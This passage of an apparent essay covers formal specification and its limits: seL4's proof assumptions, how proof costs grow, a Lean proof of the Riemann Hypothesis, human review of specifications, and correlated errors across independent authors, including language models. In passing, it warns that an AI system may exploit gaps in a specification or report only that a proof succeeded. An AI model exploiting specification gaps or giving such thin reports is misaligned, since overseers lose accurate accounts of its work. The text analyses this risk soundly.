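This theorem cannot show that the specified behaviour is the intended behaviour, so the team also proved properties of the specification itself. These include integrity, which means that nobody can change data without permission, and confidentiality, which means that a program can learn nothing about programs it is supposed to be isolated from. These properties are much shorter than a description of the whole kernel, so they are easier for people to check. But they cover only what somebody thought to ask for, and the seL4 project warns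 that users may expect things of the kernel that none of the proved properties capture.

The proofs also rest on assumptions about everything around the C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them for readers unfamiliar with formal verification. For each assumption, the right-hand column below gives an example of what could go wrong if it were false.

| Assumption | Possible failure |
|---|---|
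| The assembly code is correct | The kernel resumes a program in the wrong state |
| The boot code, about 1,200 lines, starts the kernel properly | The kernel begins in a state the proof never considered |
| The caches behave as advertised and the kernel manages them correctly | The kernel reads out-of-date data |
| No device writes to memory behind the processor's back | A faulty disk controller overwrites the kernel |
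| The model includes every route by which information can leak | A program works out a secret by timing how long operations take |

The developers know that the last assumption is false. Their model does not include time, so the confidentiality proof covers only leaks through stored data. They chose this limit and published it, so it is not an authoring error. The list of assumptions makes the system easier to trust, since people can check a few assumptions by other means instead of reading thousands of lines of code.

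Virtual memory, the mechanism that gives each program its own view of the computer's memory, is harder to handle. It can change how the kernel's own memory accesses work, so the team identified conditions under which it causes no problems and proved that the kernel meets them. But the machine-checked proof does not show that these conditions are complete, and every proof would still go through if the team had forgotten one. The team acknowledges on the page that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

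People specifying other verified systems face different questions. The compiler CompCert has to produce machine code that behaves like the original C program, so its specification must define what C programs mean. It need not define the purpose of any particular program, and a payroll program that wrongly rounds every payment down will still do so after compilation. FSCQ, a file system designed to survive crashes, needs a rule for what may be on the disk after a power cut. The rule cannot require that nothing is ever lost, because the computer may not have written the newest data to disk yet. Fonseca's team found that IronFleet's specification left out repeated requests.

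### How proof costs grow with the specification

A specification that describes everything a program does tends to grow with the program. Klein and colleagues compared the specification of each seL4 function with the C code behind it and found a close linear relationship between their sizes. They acknowledge that this might seem worrying, since large programs will need large specifications. They propose proving short properties about the large specification, as they did with integrity.

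Proofs grow faster than their specifications. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems used to build a large proof. The lemmas came from four parts of the seL4 project and two other large software proofs, and their proofs totalled about 215,000 lines.

Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, explains how the team measured the sizes of statements and proofs. The size of a statement is the number of distinct definitions a reader would need to understand it fully, including any that those definitions depend on. For example, if "aisle" depends on a map and the map depends on a coordinate system, all three count toward the size of the short statement "The robot is not in the aisle." The size of a proof is the number of lines needed to state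 and prove the lemma, including any other lemmas it uses from the same project.

In all six projects, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size, so a statement with twice as many definitions needed about four times as many lines of proof. Matichuk attributes this to invariants, which are properties that must hold before and after everything the kernel does. Engineers have to show that each operation preserves each invariant, so going from ten operations and ten invariants to 20 of each raises the number of checks from 100 to 400. Kernel code is hard to divide into independent parts, so engineers can't easily avoid checking every combination.

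R², the share of the variation in proof size that the fitted curve accounts for, initially ranged from 0.154 to 0.845 across the projects. In the project with the worst fit, many lemmas mentioned large definitions that their proofs never used. A statement such as "Either the robot obeys its rules or it doesn't" is true whatever the rules are, but the measure still counts every definition in them. When the researchers excluded definitions that a proof did not use, R² rose to between 0.73 and 0.937. This adjustment requires a finished proof, so a manager could only approximate it when estimating costs in advance.

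| Relationship | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specification size and code size | Each seL4 function | Linear, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.95 for two specifications |
| Proof size and human effort | Parts of the seL4 project | Linear, R² = 0.914 |
| Statement size and proof size | 15,018 lemmas in six projects | Quadratic, adjusted R² = 0.73 to 0.937 |
| The same relationship in a public archive of proofs | About 200 articles, many on pure mathematics | Quadratic with R² above 0.7 in only about 50 |

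Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) also found that effort rose in proportion to lines of proof in nine projects connected with seL4. Together, the results suggest that doubling a specification roughly quadruples the effort of proving that a program meets it. At that rate, a kernel with twice the specification would have taken 80 person-years instead of 20. Klein and colleagues present the combined result cautiously because the studies measured different things, and nobody has shown that the number of definitions in a lemma tracks the number of lines in a specification.

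The quadratic relationship also makes lines of proof per line of code a misleading way to compare projects, as microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) points out. The original seL4 proof had about 27 lines for each verified line of C. If the pattern held, a kernel twice as large would need about 53 per line, even if its engineers worked just as efficiently.

No formula of this kind can apply to every theorem. Matichuk's counterexample is Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated in one line but took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The quadratic pattern describes software whose proofs are laborious but not mathematically deep. People guided the prover in every proof in the data.

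### A 17-million-line proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points are closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper.

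Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the statement that the code proves. In ordinary notation it reads:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, and its definition of the hypothesis predates Alpöge's proof. The statement from the two communities reports four checks:

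- experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition
- dozens of people had compiled the code without errors
- two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the one in Mathlib
- several independent programs had checked the logic of the proof

Computers do nearly all the work in the last three. One of the independent checkers checked the whole exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on Sutherland's machine. A bug in one checker might let a false proof through, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written checkers in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Comparing the statements guards against a proof that is valid but establishes something easier than the theorem in its title.

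Wider acceptance will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a further wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein had posted a draft explaining the methods, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reported a few days later that no conventional account of the argument was available. Alpöge admitted that the code was "full of garbage" and said the proof could probably be much shorter, so its length is a poor measure of the problem's difficulty.

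### Reading the statement

Even when a computer has checked a proof, someone still has to read the theorem statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

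A competent reader can spot this in two lines, but other statements are much longer. The post describes a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions because Mathlib lacks some of the concepts. The AI company Axiom has announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. The post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

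The author considers Axiom's success in proving the theorem to be by far the best evidence that its statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But if a definition were too loose and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker but still provable, as with many of the omissions in CLEVER.

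Readers can also assume that a proof covers more than its authors claimed. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with accompanying Lean code. In about 38 cases, according to the same post, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but someone who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

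### From a famous conjecture to an AI objective

The Riemann Hypothesis is about as easy to specify as an important statement can be. Mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for generations, and the Lean version is one line long. That line depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, but many people use Mathlib and can test the definition against known facts. For instance, if the definition gave the wrong value for ζ(2), someone trying to prove the familiar value would fail. The hypothesis also concerns only mathematical objects, so nobody has to specify how its terms apply to physical data such as camera images.

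The owners of the warehouse robot have none of these advantages. Suppose an AI system proves that the robot obeys its rule about orders, and the owners apply the same four checks. Three of them work as well for the robot as for the Riemann Hypothesis: the code compiles, the theorem matches the rule in the owners' file, and several independent programs accept the proof. For the fourth, the owners have no definition that experts agreed on beforehand. They must compare the rule with what they want, and notice for themselves that it allows the robot to make only one delivery after forty orders.

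Metz reports in the *New York Times* that several AI companies want to use Lean to verify the world's software. Experts can take years to verify a program by hand, and the companies hope to do it in hours or days. But someone must first specify how the program should behave, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will happen once people use it. An AI system meant to act in many different settings has the same problem on a larger scale.

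Faster proofs could even make authoring errors more common. When doubling a specification quadruples the work, engineers have a good reason to leave out clauses they don't need. If AI does the proving, an extra hundred clauses may add almost nothing to their work, although each one is another chance to make a mistake. Automation may also remove the benefit Smith saw in attempting a proof, that the work exposes mistakes. A person who spends months trying to prove that the robot handles orders correctly may eventually wonder why the rule has no deadline, while an AI system may finish the proof overnight and report only that it succeeded.

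## Review of specifications by people

When an AI system writes the proofs, people have to find mistakes in the specification, such as a missing deadline, by reading it. Software developers have reviewed one another's work for decades, and some teams have measured their defect yield, the share of existing errors that a review finds. Most of these measurements come from reviews of programs, where the reviewer can compare the code with a document describing what it should do. A reviewer of an AI system's objectives may have no such document.

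### How an inspection works

The best-known kind of review is the inspection, which Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described in 1976 after about three years of use at IBM. It normally involves four people. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, runs it. The others are the designer of the program, the coder who turned the design into code, and a tester. If one person has done several of these jobs, programmers from similar projects fill the empty places. The inspection then has five steps:

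1. The designer gives the team an overview. Teams can skip this step when they inspect code.
2. Each member prepares alone by studying the documents, a ranking of the errors that recent inspections found most often, and a checklist of clues to those errors.
3. The team meets, and a reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the design aloud. The reader covers every piece of logic and follows every branch at least once. When someone spots an error, the moderator records its type and severity, and the team moves on without looking for a solution.
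4. The designer or coder fixes everything in the moderator's report, which is due within a day.
5. The moderator checks the fixes. If they changed more than 5 per cent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Paraphrasing lets the person who wrote the design hear how the reader understands it. Suppose a team inspects the warehouse robot's rule about orders. The reader might say, "Whenever an order arrives, the robot delivers it," and the author could object that the formula doesn't link each delivery to a particular order. A tester who tried to write a test that fails when a delivery is late would discover that the formula allows any delay. But everyone might instead accept the paraphrase because it matches what they want the rule to mean.

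For systems software, Fagan recommends planning for about 125 lines of code an hour in preparation and 150 an hour in the meeting. At those rates, a team of four spends about 59 person-hours on a thousand lines, not counting time to fix errors. Teams find fewer errors after about two hours, so he limits them to two two-hour sessions a day. Inspectors of a business program went four to six times faster.

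Fagan says that reviewers find most errors in the meeting. Tian's textbook slides, *Software Quality Engineering* (2007), summarise later findings that reviewers detect most defects during preparation and use the meeting to consolidate them. If so, a team could drop the meeting, as some later variants of the method do, and save nearly half the time.

### Measuring the yield

Fagan defines the yield, which he calls error detection efficiency, as

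errors found by the inspection / errors in the product before the inspection × 100

An inspection's yield, the share of errors it finds, is hard to measure because nobody knows the total number of errors. For a 4,439-statement program written at the insurance company Aetna, Fagan used the errors that people eventually found as the total. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements, and testing by the developers then found 8 more per thousand. The acceptance test and six months of use revealed no others, so the total was 46 per thousand and the yield was 82 per cent. In a systems programming project, inspections found about two-thirds of all the errors reported during development.

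This calculation overstates the yield because it leaves out errors that nobody has run into. If Aetna's program still contained 10 hidden errors per thousand statements, the true yield was 68 per cent. Fagan was also promoting the method he measured, and he warns that his figures only illustrate what some projects achieved.

He also uses the yield to estimate how many errors remain. If inspectors find 10 errors, about 40 remain at a yield of 20 per cent, 10 at 50 per cent, and two or three at 80 per cent. The same count may therefore come from a nearly clean document or a very bad one, depending on a yield that the team has to assume from earlier projects.

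Most of the logic errors that inspectors found in the Aetna results were things missing from the program, which is encouraging for specifications because it shows that reviewers can find omissions. But Fagan requires the team to have all the higher-level documents at the meeting and counts any departure from them as an error, so a reviewer can find a missing step by comparing the program with the design. The warehouse owners have no higher-level document that mentions the loading bay, so a reviewer would have to think of it unprompted.

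A checklist can supply some of the prompting. The question "Does every 'eventually' have a deadline?" would catch the fault in the order rule, and an author could ask it of every other rule. However, people add a question to a checklist after they have seen the mistake somewhere, so a checklist helps less with a system that does things no earlier system did.

### Naur's text-formatting problem

In 1969 the computer scientist Peter Naur published a short program for laying out text, with a proof that it met its requirements. The program takes words separated by spaces or line breaks and rearranges them into lines. Each line should hold as many words as possible without exceeding a maximum length, and no word may be split.

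John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart later found seven errors in Naur's program, ranging from minor to serious, according to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a blog post about a paper by Bertrand Meyer. They were defending testing against people who thought only proofs could establish correctness, and they used the program as one of several examples of "proved" programs that did not work properly.

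Goodenough and Gerhart blamed part of the trouble on Naur's requirements. One gap is easy to see once somebody points it out. If the maximum line length is 10 and the text contains the word "specification", which has 13 letters, no layout obeys the rules. So they rewrote the requirements with particular care, and remarked on how difficult it was to make them precise. The new version was longer and dealt with errors in the input.

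Meyer (1985) chose this version for criticism in *On Formalism in Specifications* because its authors had been so careful. He lists seven "sins" of specifications in ordinary language and finds six of them in this one. For instance, the text requires the output to correspond to the input up to the point of an error, but does not define that point. If the fourth word is too long, the program could stop after the third word or after as many letters of the fourth as fit. The text also refers to lines well before it defines them, and it prescribes a special end-of-text character that only some computers of the time needed.

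Experts can also disagree about whether a passage is faulty. Meyer sees a contradiction because the text describes the input as a sequence of characters in one place and as a sequence of words in another. A commenter on the blog post replies that the text says only that the input can be viewed as a sequence of words, which is compatible with its being a sequence of characters. The post also argues that one item Meyer lists under another "sin" doesn't fit his own definition of that sin.

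Some of these faults could not occur in a formula, because a formal language defines what each sentence means. "The point of an error" would have to refer to something definite. Meyer's remedy was to write a formal specification first and then base a short English description on it, because formal notation forces authors to answer questions they might never ask in prose. But a formula can still leave out a case or prescribe an unnecessary detail, and the author may answer one of those questions wrongly.

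The episode is famous because so much went wrong, so it doesn't show how often careful review fails. In *Observations of Fallibility in Applications of Modern Programming Methodologies*, Gerhart and Yelowitz (1976) found errors, inconsistencies or confusing points in various other published algorithms, many of which were used to teach formal specification and correctness proofs. They were also looking for faulty examples, so their findings don't show how often review fails either. Still, specialists had written these short texts to demonstrate precision, and the mistakes remained at publication.

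### A review of 300 machine-written specifications

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to write Lean specifications for 3,037 programming exercises from the website LeetCode. Each specification has a precondition, which states which inputs are valid, and a postcondition, which states which outputs are correct. The models also wrote a second version of each postcondition that a computer can run on test cases, and AI agents then tried to prove that the two versions agree.

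One team member with Lean experience reviewed 300 of these exercises without AI help. The reviewer compared each exercise's precondition, both forms of its postcondition and its program with the English description. An error counted only if the reviewer supplied a test case that exposed it, a written explanation, and a corrected file that passed the existing tests. This rule makes false alarms unlikely, but it could have excluded some real errors that were hard to demonstrate.

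The review found errors in 21 of the 300 exercises, and an attempt to prove a program correct exposed an error in one more, bringing the total to 7.3 per cent. In about half of these 22, the error was in the program rather than the specification. All the specifications had already passed test cases and checks by AI judges, so first drafts would have contained more errors. Auditors found a much higher rate, 50 per cent, in CLEVER, whose authors had also reviewed one another's specifications, but nobody recorded how many errors that earlier review had removed.

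The reviewer found errors in 7 of the 72 easy exercises and in only 4 of the 73 hard ones. The AI models may have taken more care over the hard ones, errors in hard specifications may be harder to see, or the difference may be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues compared the review with the proof attempts on the 14 errors that they found in the specifications:

| How the team found the error | Number of errors |
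|---|---|
| Review only | 9 |
| Both review and proof attempts | 3 |
| Proof attempts only | 2 |

For the nine errors that only the review found, the agents had proved that the two forms of the postcondition agreed. The proof could not reveal these errors because both forms contained the same misunderstanding of the exercise.

One of the two errors that the reviewer missed was in a clause of this shape:

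for every i, i < n → A ↔ B

The double arrow means "exactly when". A reader would naturally take the clause to mean that, for every i below n, A holds exactly when B does. Lean instead groups it as (i < n → A) ↔ B. When i is n or more, the part in brackets is automatically true, so the clause also requires B to hold. No possible output satisfied the postcondition, even though it looked right. In the other case, the runnable form compared distances using approximate decimal arithmetic, which Lean's logic cannot be used to reason about, so nobody could prove or disprove that the two forms agreed.

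### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Reviewers can use the overlap between the errors found by the two methods to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists use the same technique, called capture–recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If 60 per cent of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 60 per cent of all the fish.

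Here the review "caught" 12 errors and the proof attempts caught 5, of which the review had caught 3. The review therefore seems to have found three-fifths of the errors, which puts the total at

12 × 5 / 3 = 20

The team found 14 different errors, so about six would remain. The estimated total is very sensitive to the overlap. With the same two catches, an overlap of four errors would have given 15, and an overlap of two would have given 30.

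The calculation also assumes that the methods are independent, meaning that an error the review finds is no more or less likely than any other to show up in a proof attempt. Suppose there are 20 errors, ten misunderstandings and ten slips in notation. A reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of finding each misunderstanding and a 10 per cent chance of finding each slip, and a proof attempt has the reverse chances. Each finds ten errors on average, but they have only about 1.8 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 56. If instead ten of the errors are easy for both to find and ten are hard for both, with the same percentages, they have about 8.2 in common and the formula gives about 12.

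The AUXSPEC specifications look more like the example that gave 56. Proof attempts can't detect a misunderstanding that both forms of a postcondition share, and a human reader can easily miss a bracketing error, so the estimate of 20 may be too high. But neither method would find a requirement that is also missing from the English description, and such errors make the estimate too low. A yield of about 60 per cent for one careful reviewer is plausible compared with Fagan's figures for whole teams, but it is based on five errors.

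Wang and colleagues also had two reviewers check specifications written by models the team had trained. Each reviewed 60, including 20 that both saw. They agreed on all 20 and found the same two errors, so the formula gives a total of 2 × 2 / 2 = 2, which suggests that they missed none. But both followed the same list of questions, so they may have missed the same errors. They found ten errors in the 100 specifications overall, all of them preconditions that left out a limit stated in the exercise, such as the permitted range of a number.

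### What remains after a review

If each clause has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and a review removes 60 per cent of the errors, the chance falls to 0.4 per cent per clause. Under the growth model, the probability that at least one error remains in 100 clauses is then 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33 per cent.

| Errors the review removes | Chance of an error left in 100 clauses | Chance of an error left in 500 clauses |
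|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 99% |
| 60% | 33% | 87% |
| 82% | 16% | 59% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% |

Review is worth doing, since even the lower yield nearly halves the risk at 100 clauses. But to bring the risk down to 1 per cent, a team would have to find 99 of every 100 errors. Five successive reviews that each removed 60 per cent of the remaining errors would achieve this. In practice, later reviews would probably remove less, because the errors that survive tend to be hard for people to see. Repairs can also introduce new errors, which is why Fagan's moderator has to check them.

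These probabilities are calculated as if all errors were equally easy to find. If reviewers mostly catch wrong clauses and miss absent ones, most of the remaining errors will be omissions, which are the most dangerous kind when a system exploits gaps.

### Reading at the speed of machine writing

AI models can now write specifications much faster than people can review them. In the AUXSPEC project, writing and checking the specification and program for an exercise took a median of 23 minutes and cost 65 cents on average, and the models could work on many exercises at once. At CLEVER's review time of 15 minutes per specification, one person would need about 760 hours to review all 3,037 AUXSPEC specifications. The AUXSPEC team reviewed 300. If the other 2,737 are similar, around 80 of them contain the kind of error that only the review found, despite a valid proof that the two forms of the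 postcondition agree.

When specifications are used as training data, 80 wrong ones may be tolerable, and reviewing a sample is enough to estimate the error rate. The owners of a single important system cannot rely on a sample in the same way, because the sample may not include the clause that matters.

A project could probably have people read its whole specification once. Axiom's classification theorem is an extreme case, with about 5,600 lines of definitions. At Fagan's rates for code, four reviewers would each spend about 45 hours preparing and 37 hours in meetings, roughly 330 hours in total. Lean definitions may well take longer to read than 1970s code, but even three times that total would be far less than the 20 person-years that seL4's original proof took.

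Reviewers would find frequent changes harder to keep up with. Under Fagan's rule, changing more than 5 per cent of those definitions, or 280 lines, means inspecting everything again. An AI system could rewrite that much every night, but each inspection would take the team at least two weeks. The owners would have to limit how often the specification changes, or accept that people have read only parts of the current version.

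Reviewers can save time by concentrating on the errors that a particular author tends to make, and Fagan's ranked lists are meant to help them do this. This may work well with AI authors. All ten errors in the second AUXSPEC review were in preconditions, so a reviewer with limited time would know to check those first.

Reading an English summary instead of the formulas is a more tempting way to save time. Another reader who commented on *On formalism in specifications* warns that many people who are given both a mathematical specification and an English one will ignore the mathematics. A summary helps only if it describes the formula as written. For the clause with the misleading brackets, a summary of the intended meaning would have been sensible, and a reviewer who read only that summary would have approved a specification that no program can satisfy.

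## Several authors working independently

Reviewers who have read a draft may find it hard to think of what it leaves out. The owners of a system could instead ask several people to write the specification separately, from the same description of the system's purpose, and compare the results. A difference between two specifications means that at least one author made a mistake or the description was unclear. The owners may take agreement as evidence that both specifications are right, but this evidence is weaker the more often separate authors make the same mistake.

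### Comparing specifications

Suppose two authors each write the warehouse robot's rule about orders. One writes G(order → F delivered), and the other requires delivery within 30 minutes. A tool can search for a run that satisfies one formula and violates the other. If no such run exists, the formulas are equivalent. Here it would find a run in which a parcel arrives after 40 minutes. Without reading either formula, the owners can say whether they would accept that, so the comparison exposes an omission that a proof attempt would probably miss. They may also realise they had never decided whether a delivery could take that long, as with the CLEVER tasks that had two defensible readings.

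*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions two early attempts to use more than one specification. Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two specifications written independently in a formal language, checked them mathematically for consistency, and repaired the faults before anyone wrote a program. Kelly and Avizienis used specifications in three different languages, but one person wrote all three, and someone who forgets a requirement in one language will probably forget it in the other two.

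Most of the evidence about whether separate authors err together comes from a related technique, N-version programming. Separate teams write whole programs from one specification, all the programs run on the same inputs, and the system normally uses the majority's output. Some systems with only two programs stop safely when the outputs differ. Swedish State Railways, for example, turned the signals red in the Gothenburg area when this happened.

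A vote has to settle each disagreement immediately, so a wrong majority wins. People comparing specifications have time to ask the owners, so one correct author is enough to expose an error. Voting also doesn't protect against a mistake in the specification, because every team builds that mistake into its program. If the robot's specification lacks a deadline, three programs that meet the specification can all deliver late and still agree with one another.

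Two faulty programs may give different wrong outputs, and the difference would reveal an error. A specification can only allow or forbid a given run, so if two authors are both wrong about a run, their specifications must agree on it, and comparing them on that run won't reveal the error.

### An experiment with 27 programs

Supporters of N-version programming assumed that separately written programs fail independently. If so, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would both fail on only one in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption.

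Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system from the same requirements document. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to produce 241 results, and any wrong result counted as a failure.

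A program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Each program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier study. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time.

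If failures are independent, the probability that two or more programs fail on the same test is

1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

where P(none fails) is the product of each program's probability of success. With the failure rates in the experiment, this predicts about 126 coincident failures in a million tests. There were 1,255, and in two tests eight programs failed at once. The total was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

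Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. An author could easily leave the same case out of a specification. The shared faults all involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from students taking the same class.

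The experiment could not detect mistakes in the requirements document. The students' programs and the 28th program all followed it, so if it had stated a condition wrongly, all 28 could have given the same wrong answer and the test would have counted this as a success. Knight and Leveson had corrected the document after problems in the earlier study, and they believed that none of the shared faults came from it. Their result therefore applies to specification authors only by analogy, although turning English requirements into exact statements is much the same kind of work.

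### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. Knight and Leveson (1990) quote and answer their complaints in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics called the students' work a casual classroom exercise, with a specification of only six pages and too little testing. In their own experiment at UCLA, which used six programming languages, the critics had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs and that the 200 test cases were only an entry check. They added that UCLA's specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ.

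They also pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because programs can fail on the same input through different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. They found no sign that anyone had tested the UCLA programs for such failures. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt and colleagues reported a NASA project that did test for them, using 20 programs from four universities. The group included John Kelly, one of the critics, and it also rejected independence.

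Even so, voting reduced the average failure rate in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's, single programs failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs and groups of three on 0.004 per cent. In NASA's, the figures were 0.6 and 0.02 per cent. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that some of Knight and Leveson's groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

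### Why separate authors err together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why independence was unlikely. Their model was about programs, but it works equally well for specifications. Let θ(x) be the probability that an author picked at random gets case x wrong. If two authors have no contact, their errors on that case are independent, and both get it wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all cases gives

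P(both err) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average over cases, weighted by how often each arises, so (E[θ])² is the probability that both authors err if their errors are independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between cases and is zero only if all cases are equally hard. Otherwise, one author's error suggests that the case is hard, which makes it more likely that the other author also got it wrong.

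Suppose two authors each err on 1 per cent of cases on average, and all their errors fall within the same 2 per cent of cases, where each independently has an even chance of being wrong. Both then err on 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.5 per cent of cases. If their errors were independent across all cases, both would err on only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 per cent, one-fiftieth as many. When the two authors agree about a case, the chance that they are wrong falls only from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

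The table shows how often every author errs on the same case, so that comparing their specifications reveals nothing.

| Authors | Independent errors | Even chance of error in 2% of cases | Everyone errs in the same 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.06% | 1% |

When everyone has the same misconception, as in the right-hand column, adding authors doesn't help. A majority vote can even be wrong more often than a single author. If each of three authors has a 70 per cent chance of getting a case wrong, all three get it wrong 34 per cent of the time, but a majority gets it wrong 78 per cent of the time.

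Suppose a specification has 100 clauses, each author has a 1 per cent chance of getting any given clause wrong, and authors who get the same clause wrong do so in the same way. Under the growth model, a single author has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. If two authors both err on 0.5 per cent of clauses, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one mistake goes undetected when their versions are compared. If their errors were independent, the chance would be 1 per cent. Having a reviewer who finds 60 per cent of a single author's errors would reduce the 63 per cent to 33 per cent, probably for less work than a second author would need.

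Real authors' errors may overlap much less than in this example. Knight and Leveson's tables imply that when one of their programs failed a test, another program picked at random failed the same test about 1.8 per cent of the time. This is far more than the 0.05 per cent that independence predicts, but comparing the two outputs would still have exposed about 98 per cent of the failures. The CLEVER audit suggests something similar for specifications, since GPT-5.4 and Kimi rarely repeated the errors that Claude caught in the references.

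Nobody can safely assume that the overlap will be this low on a new project. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that separately written versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs.

### Deliberately different methods

Project managers can try to make authors err on different cases by giving them different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the error probabilities for authors using methods A and B, then

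P(both err) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same cases tend to be hard with both methods, and negative if cases that are hard with one tend to be easy with the other. Suppose again that each author has an even chance of error in 2 per cent of cases and makes no errors in the rest. If the two methods have no hard cases in common, the authors never err together, which is better than independence. If the methods share half of their hard cases, the authors err together on 0.25 per cent of cases, still 25 times as often as independence predicts.

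For the warehouse robot, one author could formalise the owners' description while another writes a rule to prevent each accident in the records, such as someone being hit in the loading bay. A person and an AI model might also make a useful pair, since the CLEVER team and Claude tended to make different kinds of mistake.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data and found a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment. A second author who uses a different method can also miss more than one who uses the original method, if the different method is much worse.

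### Correlated errors between language models

AI models make it easy to add more authors. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems in place of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

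Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, a threefold improvement compared with roughly seventeenfold for the students' programs. However, more than two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson used the same specification but attributed none of their shared failures to it. One possible reason is that their students could email questions, and everyone received the answer if a question revealed a general flaw. Ron and colleagues also wrote their own reference program, so where the specification is ambiguous, some agents may have failed together only because they chose a reasonable reading that differed from the one used in the reference program.

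Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A single program passed every test for its problem 88 per cent of the time, and a vote among five programs raised this to 91 per cent. This gain was 44 per cent of what would have been expected if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30 per cent when all the programs came from one model. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. Asking one model for five specifications is therefore probably a poor substitute for asking five authors.

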